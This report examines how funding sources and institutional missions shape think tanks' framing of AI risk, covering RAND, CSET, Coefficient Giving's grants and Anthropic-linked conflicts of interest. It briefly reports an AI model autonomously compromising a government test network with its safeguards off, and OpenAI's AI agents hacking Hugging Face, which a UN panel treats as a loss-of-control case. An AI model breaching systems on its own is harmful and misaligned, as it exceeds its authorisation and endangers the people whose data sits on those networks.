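# How funding and institutional missions shape what think tanks say about AI risk

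## What think tanks are, who pays them and how they describe AI risk

A think tank is an organisation that produces research and advice meant to influence public policy, without being a government department or a company. Its staff write reports, brief officials, testify to legislators, talk to journalists and sometimes draft laws. Most think tanks are nonprofits with little to sell to the public, so their money usually comes from foundations, governments, companies or rich individuals.

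Artificial intelligence has given think tanks a lot of work. Few legislators can judge the technology for themselves, so outside experts have an unusual say in which of its dangers get attention first. Some of these experts worry mainly about criminals using AI, while others worry about China, losing control of AI systems, or the harm AI already does. Still others think regulation would do more harm than the technology. Many of the people paying for this advice have a stake in what the experts conclude. This report examines how far that money and think tanks' own missions explain what they say about AI risk.

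Think tanks like to call themselves independent, but the sociologist Thomas Medvetz has suggested defining them by the foundations, agencies, activist networks and businesses they depend on, as On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) recounts. This dependence takes quite different forms.

### Kinds of institution

RAND, in California, is the standard example of a contract research body, which carries out studies that clients commission. It began in 1946 as a project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. In its FAQ, RAND describes its topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests" and says it does not advocate for specific policies. It also runs four federally funded research centres, which are outside bodies that work for a government sponsor. RAND lists three for the defence department and one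 for homeland security.

University centres write mainly for officials rather than academics. The best known in AI policy is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Such a centre is usually legally part of its university and files no tax return of its own, so outsiders learn who funds it only if the centre or the donor discloses this.

Ideological institutes start from a political outlook. The Center for American Progress is on the American centre-left, the Heritage Foundation is on the right, and the Adam Smith Institute in London favours free markets. Readers can often guess what one of their papers will conclude.

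Advocacy groups publish research to help get a particular policy adopted. Several interested in AI appeared in Washington in 2023. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes one, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which launched that August. By October it had published polling, met two dozen lawmakers and made plans to lobby formally.

Industry-funded institutes draw much of their money from the companies whose rules they write about. They are the hardest kind to recognise from outside, because an institute can have both an ideology and industry donors. A London School of Economics blog post (2017) cites research by TobaccoTactics, a project that monitors the tobacco industry, which found that the Adam Smith Institute and two other British free-market institutes had taken undisclosed tobacco money. All three had produced research that lobbyists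 then used against anti-smoking rules. Free-market institutes might well have opposed those rules without the money, and almost every dispute about think-tank funding eventually meets the same difficulty in telling whether money changed an institute's position.

The older foreign-policy institutes, such as the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, Chatham House in London and the Atlantic Council in Washington, do not fit neatly into this scheme. They get their money from memberships, gifts and grants, and they publish writers who disagree with one another.

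### Kinds of money

Two things matter about a payment: who picks the question, and what the payer can do if the answer is unwelcome.

| Kind of money | Who picks the question | What the payer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Government contract | The agency, in the contract | Reject the work, sometimes restrict publication, stop buying |
| Project grant | The institute proposes, the funder chooses among proposals | Decline to renew |
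| General support | The institute | Decline to renew |
| Gift at a director's discretion | The director personally | Decline to renew, especially if the director leaves |
| Corporate membership | The institute; members get events and access to its experts | Let the membership lapse |
| Endowment | The institute, within terms the donor set at the start | Very little, since the institute already holds the capital |

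The table lists funding arrangements from most to least formal control, but funders also have informal influence. A foundation that supplies half of an institute's budget as general support has no say over any single paper, but the director will still keep in mind when the grant expires. A company that pays one of two hundred membership fees has much less leverage. A donor who lets the director decide how to spend the money has already made the important choice by choosing which director to fund.

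RAND combines these funding streams. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* report revenue of $555.7 million for the year to September 2025. Contracts and grants brought in $426.2 million, and federal agencies supplied 92% of the American part of that. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025) ranks RAND 99th among federal contractors, with $262.9 million of revenue, about two-thirds of it from defence.

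Contributions were much smaller, at $96.7 million, though they had nearly tripled in a year. Donors attached conditions to at least $71.9 million of them. The figure may be higher, because the accounts count a gift as unrestricted if RAND meets the donor's condition within the same year. Such conditional gifts can pay for new parts of an institution. By the end of a fundraising campaign that raised more than $466 million, RAND had set up 18 new centres, institutes and chairs, along with a research division for global and emerging risks (RAND, 2024).

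RAND's leaders have even less money that they can direct themselves. In 2025 they drew $10.7 million, about 2% of the year's expenses, from funds that the board had set aside. RAND uses its endowment and philanthropic gifts for projects "too new or too urgent" to attract ordinary clients. Gifts therefore probably matter more for a young subject like AI risk than their share of the budget suggests, since they can pay for work that no agency has yet thought to commission.

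Money can also change hands more than once before it reaches a researcher, so a list of direct donors can be accurate but leave out the original source. Matsakis traced the funding of another new group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, to Rethink Priorities, a think tank with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million for work on AI governance from Open Philanthropy. That foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

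### What American groups must disclose

Most American think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) group, legally a social welfare organisation, can lobby without limit on its subject, but its donors generally get no deduction. Some institutes have one of each. The Center for American Progress, for instance, has a 501(c)(4) affiliate, the Center for American Progress Action Fund.

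Both kinds generally file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. They must give a copy to anyone who asks, as Nonprofit Issues' *Must we publicly disclose the names of donors on Schedule B* explains. An attachment, Schedule B, lists large contributors, but a tax-exempt organisation can generally leave their names and addresses out of the public copy, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. The exceptions are political organisations under section 527 of the tax code and private foundations, which are charities that typically get their money from one family or company.

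A 501(c)(3) charity that files Schedule B reports the names of its substantial donors to the IRS in confidence. Under regulations of May 2020, a 501(c)(4) group may report only the amounts and keep the names in its own files in case of an examination, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). The IRS reasoned that it did not need the names, that redacting them took up staff time and that it might release some by accident, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Neither kind of group has to name its donors to the public.

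Disclosure beyond this is voluntary. On Think Tanks, a body that studies the sector, surveyed 335 think tanks in more than 100 countries for its 2025 report. Only 35% of the North American respondents disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. The article presenting these figures is by a researcher who co-wrote a report on the subject for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for disclosure. The survey covers only think tanks that replied, and those that hide their donors may have been less likely to do so.

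Think tanks can also become less open about their funding. The Center for American Progress stopped naming its donors in 2025, according to *US think tanks are the world's least transparent*, an article in the Quincy Institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft. The center called this a "temporary protective step" in case the Trump administration targeted its donors, so secrecy about funding doesn't always mean that a think tank has something to hide from readers.

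Even a full list of donors seldom shows what a gift was for. It typically gives only each donor's name and a range for the amount, such as $100,000 to $250,000. Tax rules don't require an institute to publish more, and general support or a corporate membership may have no specific purpose to report.

Researchers therefore often use funders' records instead. A private foundation has to publicly list the grants it pays, with the recipient and purpose of each. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from such filings, lists $50.0 million in grants to RAND between 2020 and 2024, including $39.3 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. There are also public records of federal contracts. A company that pays a think tank out of its own budget generally has no similar duty to disclose the payment.

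Outsiders can count the money think tanks get from foundations fairly closely, but they often have to guess at the money from companies. They would therefore find more foundation grants than corporate ones even if the two sums were equal.

### Frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done. For example, blaming road deaths on reckless drivers calls for more police, blaming them on badly designed junctions calls for engineers, and blaming them on unsafe cars calls for rules for manufacturers. All three descriptions can be true of the same crash. A report can therefore frame an issue without lying, and checking its facts will not reveal the frame.

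Four frames cover most of what think tanks write about the dangers of AI. A fifth position, the regulatory-cost argument, holds that regulating AI is the bigger danger. One recent event illustrates all five.

### One test, five descriptions

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, set up in November 2023, that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. It relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them hand over models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). On 1 December 2026 it published results for two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model had failed every time.

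Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The conditions favoured the model because the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) states these three limits near the top.

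In the **misuse frame**, the main danger is people using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud. The important number here is $168, because it suggests how cheap a skilled intrusion might become for a criminal with an unguarded model. This frame supports keeping safeguards on public versions, vetting whoever gets the unguarded ones and spending more on defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded broadly along these lines in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which is addressed to every organisation with a network to protect. Companies already do some vetting. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a programme that gives approved defenders a specialised model, which answered 95% of advanced security requests in testing, compared with 1.5% for the standard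 model.

In the **competition frame**, the main danger is that a rival state, usually China, overtakes the United States or its allies in AI. The test matters in this frame because an American company built the model, and the main question is how soon a Chinese company could do the same. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarises an earlier AI Security Institute analysis, which estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. The open models, which anyone can download, included China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If that gap holds, a model with close to Astra's skill could be free to download by about the middle of 2027. The natural policies are export controls on advanced chips, early access for allied defenders and few restrictions at home. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department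 strategist, had argued in June, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, that American limits on advanced models were hurting American cybersecurity and that Washington needed a strategy to stay ahead of its adversaries.

The **catastrophic-risk frame** concerns harm to a whole society or to humanity, including loss of human control over AI systems. People who hold it worry more about the model working alone for many hours, and about how badly the testers misjudged it, than about who might use it. Constantin quotes the institute's chief executive, who had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". They argue that if experts cannot predict what models will be able to do next year, governments need the power, internationally, to test models before release and to stop some of them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI*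 (2026), published the same month, proposes that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against loss of control, with the United States and China taking part.

In the **near-term-harms frame**, the main danger is damage already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, job loss, deepfakes and harm to children. Here the main concern is for people whose records are stored on poorly protected networks. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* applied this frame to Claude Mythos, a model with similar skills from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and focused on health records, financial data and intimate images. The remedies place duties on companies through minimum security standards, enforcement of privacy law, and liability when data leaks.

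People who use this frame also tend to distrust dramatic claims about what AI can do. Heidy Khlaaf is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. After a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, Khlaaf said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped it, according to the institute's *How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business*. The institute also records that Khlaaf had earlier called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos "a marketing post". The marketing objection has less force against the December test, because a government body ran it, but the security objection still has some force, because nobody was defending the network.

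The **regulatory-cost argument** holds that rules on AI would do more damage than AI itself. Its supporters can fairly reply that a test with the safeguards off shows nothing about the product on sale, and that defenders need strong models at least as much as attackers do. They want governments to publish the findings, help companies fix their networks and leave the model alone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) makes a milder, related argument about the US government's suspension of an Anthropic model that summer. It objects that, until Congress acts, officials can suspend a flagship product with little warning. This is an objection to arbitrary rules more than to rules in general.

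Writers often combine the regulatory-cost argument with the competition frame by claiming that China gains from the cost of regulation. Khlaaf sees this combination as a shield for the industry. The AI Now Institute's *Big Tech enters the war business* argues that companies present any call for accountability as a threat to the national interest.

All five descriptions are consistent with the same test results. They differ on who or what to blame, which may be the attacker, the rival state, the machine, the company or the regulator, and that choice largely determines the policy.

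### Why institutions might choose differently

There are several competing explanations for how think tanks describe AI risk. One is that a few very rich philanthropists who fear a catastrophe have paid for much of the expertise on it. Critics of the industry point to company money, which they think turns policy research against regulation. A third explanation is that institutes with security missions, such as those that work for defence departments, tend to see AI as a contest between states. Near-term harms may also get less attention because the groups that study them have less money. Or institutions may simply believe what they write, in which case funders are selecting people who already agree with them, not influencing what anyone thinks.

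## The case that philanthropy has steered policy research toward catastrophic risk

The argument about philanthropy starts from the undisputed fact that Coefficient Giving believes future AI systems could do catastrophic harm and pays people to work on the problem. Matsakis reported that by October 2023 the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

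Critics worry most about the foundation's grants to institutions that policymakers trust, such as RAND. A Senate aide knows to discount a paper from an advocacy group but has little reason to discount one from RAND. If a single donor pays for AI work at several such institutions, the aide may mistake that donor's view of which questions deserve study for agreement among independent experts. This can happen without anyone falsifying a finding or changing a sentence, because the foundation can fund people who already worry about catastrophe rather than those who study problems such as biased hiring software.

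The best-known version of this case is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). It reported that the foundation had given tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND, CSET, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and other think tanks, and was funding fellows in congressional offices. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give AI "one shot" and then move on.

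RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other risks. That is surely true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian's point was about legislators, who have much less time.

### The grants

The table combines Politico's findings with the foundation's grant pages. It also includes the grant Matsakis traced, which funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

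| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Launch funding | CSET |
| CNAS | 2020 | Politico gives no figure | Work by the researcher Paul Scharre on advanced AI | CNAS, for a named researcher |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support | CSET |
| Rethink Priorities, which funded IAPS | 2022 | $2.7 million | AI governance research | Rethink Priorities |
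| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Potential risks from advanced AI | RAND's president |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity | RAND's president |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | RAND's president |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | RAND's president |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China centre and a research fund | RAND's president |

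The RAND grants listed here total $26.5 million. Tax filings show that Good Ventures gave RAND $39.3 million between 2020 and 2024 alone, so there must have been other grants.

In all five RAND cases, Open Philanthropy left the spending to Jason Matheny. It said it made the 2024 gift partly because it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security", including at CSET, where he was the founding director. The foundation had therefore backed him at both institutions. Critics can reasonably say that it did not need to tell him what to study because it already knew what interested him.

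But Matheny's discretion also meant that money could go to work less closely tied to catastrophic risk. For the most recent gift, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists a new centre for China studies among the uses he chose. The foundation classed the gift as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, although a China centre sounds closer to the competition frame. The $6 million gift is easier to classify, because Open Philanthropy recorded that Matheny allocated all of it to the Technology and Security Policy Center.

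The Good Ventures money averages about $7.9 million a year, only 1.4% of RAND's $555.7 million revenue in the year to September 2025. Federal agencies supply far more. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a hostile report by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, puts the federal share at more than half, and RAND's accounts imply that it can't be much above 70%.

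The foundation's gifts may matter more than their share of RAND's total revenue suggests, because they go to a few subjects, while federal clients buy studies on everything from military logistics to border security. At $250,000 per researcher for salary and overheads, $6 million would pay for two dozen researchers for a year, which is enough to change what a think tank can offer Congress on a new topic.

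CSET depended on the foundation far more heavily. Politico described it in 2023 as funded "almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy, and the two grants in the table total $97 million. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, said only that the foundation was its largest donor. She also said that CSET had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers focused on the harm AI does now. Even so, a centre that relies on one donor has to consider whether that donor will renew its funding.

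The evidence on the other two institutions is thinner. Alexa Whaley, a CNAS spokesperson, said the think tank took no institutional positions and accepted money only for purposes in keeping with its mission. Matsakis reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that IAPS had been coordinating with at least one other beneficiary of the foundation, CNAS. Neither replied to requests for comment. Think tanks often coordinate, so this is weak evidence of a plan, but it does mean a legislator shouldn't treat the two as wholly separate sources.

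### Rules on independence

The grantees' main defence is that funders cannot influence their conclusions. Hiday told Politico that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes", and that the 2023 grants had no bearing on its recommendations about long-term AI dangers. Such rules probably stop a donor from editing a paper, but they do much less to limit a donor's influence over which papers get written, which is the critics' complaint.

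They may also miss work that never becomes a paper. In April 2023, the month of the first RAND grant in the table, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Alstott claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed in the email that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said this was because the document was not yet final.

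Nothing suggests that the foundation asked for the proposal. RAND says it does not advocate specific policies, but congressional staff who receive a detailed licensing plan from a RAND scientist are unlikely to treat it as a private citizen's letter. RAND's reputation probably influenced how they saw the plan more than its formal disclaimer did.

### Neglect by other funders

The foundation's better answer to the charge that it dominates the field is that hardly anyone else wanted to fund it. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, made this case in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger said people found it weird when the foundation took up AI safety about ten years ago. To him, the danger from AI seemed worth a philanthropist's attention because it had a low probability but enormous stakes. He also argued that governments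 would not move fast enough on it and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

Smith asked about Redwood Research, a safety organisation that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's AI agents had carried out. Berger said this sort of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

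This is a good defence of the foundation's judgement, but it also supports much of the critics' case. If nobody else pays for a subject, the one funder who does will largely decide which people enter it and which questions they ask first. Berger thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but might not win a majority vote. That is easy to accept for shrimp welfare, another of the foundation's interests, but harder when grants pay for advice to legislators, because priorities that most voters may not share can then shape the rules for everybody.

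Levine, the foundation's spokesman in 2023, also said it funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Its grants are public, which helped Politico's reporters build their case.

The foundation has begun to bring in other donors. It directed over $1 billion in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that more than $200 million of that came from people other than her and Moskovitz. The couple still supplied roughly four-fifths. These totals cover all its causes, including global health and farm animals, so they do not show how much it spends on AI policy.

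The foundation did not invent the concern, either. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. These results make it hard to argue that grants created the whole worry. But they do not settle whether philanthropy has shifted the emphasis of policy research, because a researcher can put the risk at 10% and still want Congress to deal with privacy first.

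### Anthropic's shares

A second charge is that the funders stand to profit. In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic, then a small company founded by former OpenAI staff. Politico also found personal ties to the company. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended at least two of the RAND gifts, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In September 2023 Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

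Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think the foundation, its funders or its grantees were acting for money. RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to put any returns from the investment back into philanthropy.

Most people who made this charge in 2023 wanted tougher rules for AI companies, but by 2026 many of its proponents wanted looser ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money, were accusing safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The super PACs' backers included OpenAI and Meta, which compete with Anthropic. Coefficient declined to comment.

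*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from Bull Moose Project, a campaign group on the right, wrote of "captive think tanks" that launder their donors' intentions. According to the New York Post's summary, $5.9 billion of the money in the title had been spent and $37.8 billion had only been pledged. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quoted that passage and called the Post's coverage deceptive.

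The accusers' motives don't make the accusation false, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, at a value of $1.5 trillion, has made it much more serious. The company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued at $112 billion. A 1% move in Anthropic's share price now changes the pledge's value by about as much as Coefficient gave away in all of 2025.

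Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI policy. Some donors will prefer to fund work on malaria or farm animal welfare, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

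Some people in the effective altruism movement share this worry. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, a March 2026 post on the movement's own forum, examines what happens when an AI company's workforce becomes the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee it. The movement has relied on one fortune before. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, some recipients of its founder's charitable money had to give it back. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that this precedent still worried likely recipients of those donations, including Coefficient.

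Berger replied to Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Berger said that it has no comparable personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which has hired away one of Coefficient's staff.

A spokesperson told The New York Times, according to Pollard, that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. This answers the crudest version of the charge, that the couple fund alarming research to make themselves richer. They still have an interest in Anthropic's success, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if the company does well. People who care a great deal about what their money can achieve may find that at least as tempting as private gain. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the stake, so outsiders cannot check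 whether it funds policy research or how soon it plans to sell.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new charitable fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but that promise does not cover its other political spending. The company is considering large donations to nonprofits, and the promise would not obviously stop it from paying for a think tank's research.

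The conflict-of-interest argument holds only if stricter rules would raise Anthropic's value, or at least not lower it. Raji reasoned that only a few companies could meet the conditions of a licence to build advanced AI, so a licensing law would entrench the leaders. Levine argued instead that such rules would burden companies with vast resources and leave smaller developers alone.

Whether regulation benefits the leading AI companies depends on the rule. A licence required only for the largest models spares a start-up today, but makes it harder for the start-up to compete once it grows. Other kinds of oversight affect the leaders first. When the US government suspended an Anthropic model in the summer of 2026, the company temporarily lost a flagship product, which no shareholder would have wanted. Someone who wanted only to raise Anthropic's share price would have to be quite selective about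 which regulations to support.

In 2023, the foundation's grantees promoted a rule that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly rejected, even though Moskovitz had invested in the company. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and Scharre also supported it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI. Clark wrote that June that it "looks like picking winners". A single post by a co-founder is thin evidence of what Anthropic wanted, and a company can profit from a rule it dislikes. Even so, this fits poorly with the theory that grantees were working for the shareholders.

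The same test is harder to run in 2026. Alexander notes that companies including Anthropic now suggest coordinating to slow AI progress, so a think tank that calls for restraint may simply be agreeing with Anthropic.

The best recent evidence against the theory comes from the Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from the foundation in late 2022. In November 2026, just before the listing, it published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* and signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The heads of the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both long associated with fear of an AI catastrophe, also signed the statement.

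Anyone trying to raise a company's share price would be unlikely to attack it in the week it goes public. But the grant was nearly four years old by then, and an institute that hopes for a share of the coming donations may feel less free to speak. The signatories agree with the super PACs about Anthropic's lobbying, but they want much stricter control of AI than the super PACs do.

### The investigations of September 2026

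Two news outlets brought these charges to a wider audience within eight days. On 17 September the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). Crozier alleged that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn the public about AI. One target was the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI in other organisations' newsrooms.

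Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, had already answered a similar charge in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, saying that Tarbell kept "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. Tarbell also says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, not their ideology.

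As with RAND, a promise not to interfere with the work does not cover the choice of subject. A newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will run more stories about AI, whoever edits them. The label "Anthropic allies" is more doubtful. NBC told its audience that the Future of Life Institute partly funds Tarbell. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic two months after Crozier's article. The label may fit Tarbell's other donors better, but evidently not everyone who fears AI is on Anthropic's side.

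The United Nations General Assembly had set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, and on 21 September the panel released its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face hack. The announcement, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), presented the incident as a real case in which an AI system had a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents.

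Four days later, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing. Byline Times reported that the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

An acknowledged conflict is a reason to examine the panel's work more closely, but it doesn't show that anyone distorted a finding. "Financed" also covers very different arrangements. Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic, while Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant for safety work in 2017, which Levine stressed was not an equity investment. A donor who makes a grant earns nothing from it when the company's value rises. The brief was also unflattering to OpenAI, since it described a breach by the company's own agents and concluded that someone had overlooked basic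 cybersecurity.

The UN's scientific panel on AI invited criticism by disclosing so little about its funding. In July, Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* pointed out that the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their outside posts matter as much as the panel's own budget. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complained that Bengio's concern with existential risk shaped how the panel defined AI. If so, Bengio's own convictions could explain it without any influence from a donor.

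Other members have ties to different interests. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine's representative objected that Russia's nominee managed a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that several members warned against apocalyptic talk the day after the brief appeared. One of them, Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Google DeepMind has at least as direct a stake in how the panel describes AI risk as any donor to safety research.

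## The case that company money turns policy research against regulation

Technology companies have a clearer interest in AI policy than philanthropists do, because rules cost them money. Critics argue that companies and their investors protect this interest by paying for research and advocacy that presents regulation as a greater danger than AI. Much of the suspicion comes from the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent decades promoting doubt about the harm their products did. Many critics of the AI industry expect it to do the same.

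In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare the debate over AI with those over tobacco and climate change. They print three calls to wait for better evidence and ask readers to guess who made each one. The calls come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. The three are hard to tell apart. A demand for evidence can serve an industry that wants delay, but people also ask for evidence when they don't have enough of it. Casper and colleagues warn against a one-dimensional view of those who make this demand for AI.

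They have a more specific complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article whose 17 authors wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt far-reaching rules. Five of the authors had company ties that the article did not list. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article now carries a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations, but it still doesn't say what they are. A legislator could easily have taken the article for the work of academics with nothing to gain.

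### Channels of influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. They did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence, which excludes failed lobbying and bad laws that no company wanted.

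Agenda-setting, or shaping the questions that policymakers ask, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Experts described companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or that governments must choose between safety and innovation. Companies also steered discussions into technical detail that officials struggle to follow. Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and the selective release of information in nine. One expert cited OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A think tank studying such a model must rely mostly on what the company chooses to publish.

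Ten interviews covered company influence on academic research, through grants and through computing power that universities cannot afford. Three experts thought something similar could happen in think tanks. This is plausible, but the study does not establish it and gives no example of a think tank that changed a conclusion for a company. One former congressional staffer pointed out that companies can back people who already sincerely agree with them, so they don't need to pay anyone to change sides.

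Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that point, though many worried about its influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is what the super PACs now accuse Anthropic of doing. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study, which came out of a RAND centre. Matheny later directed $6 million from Open Philanthropy to that centre.

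### Safety as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work to hold off regulation. They take their framework from a 2003 article about file-sharing software by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguished between avoiding existing law and changing future law.

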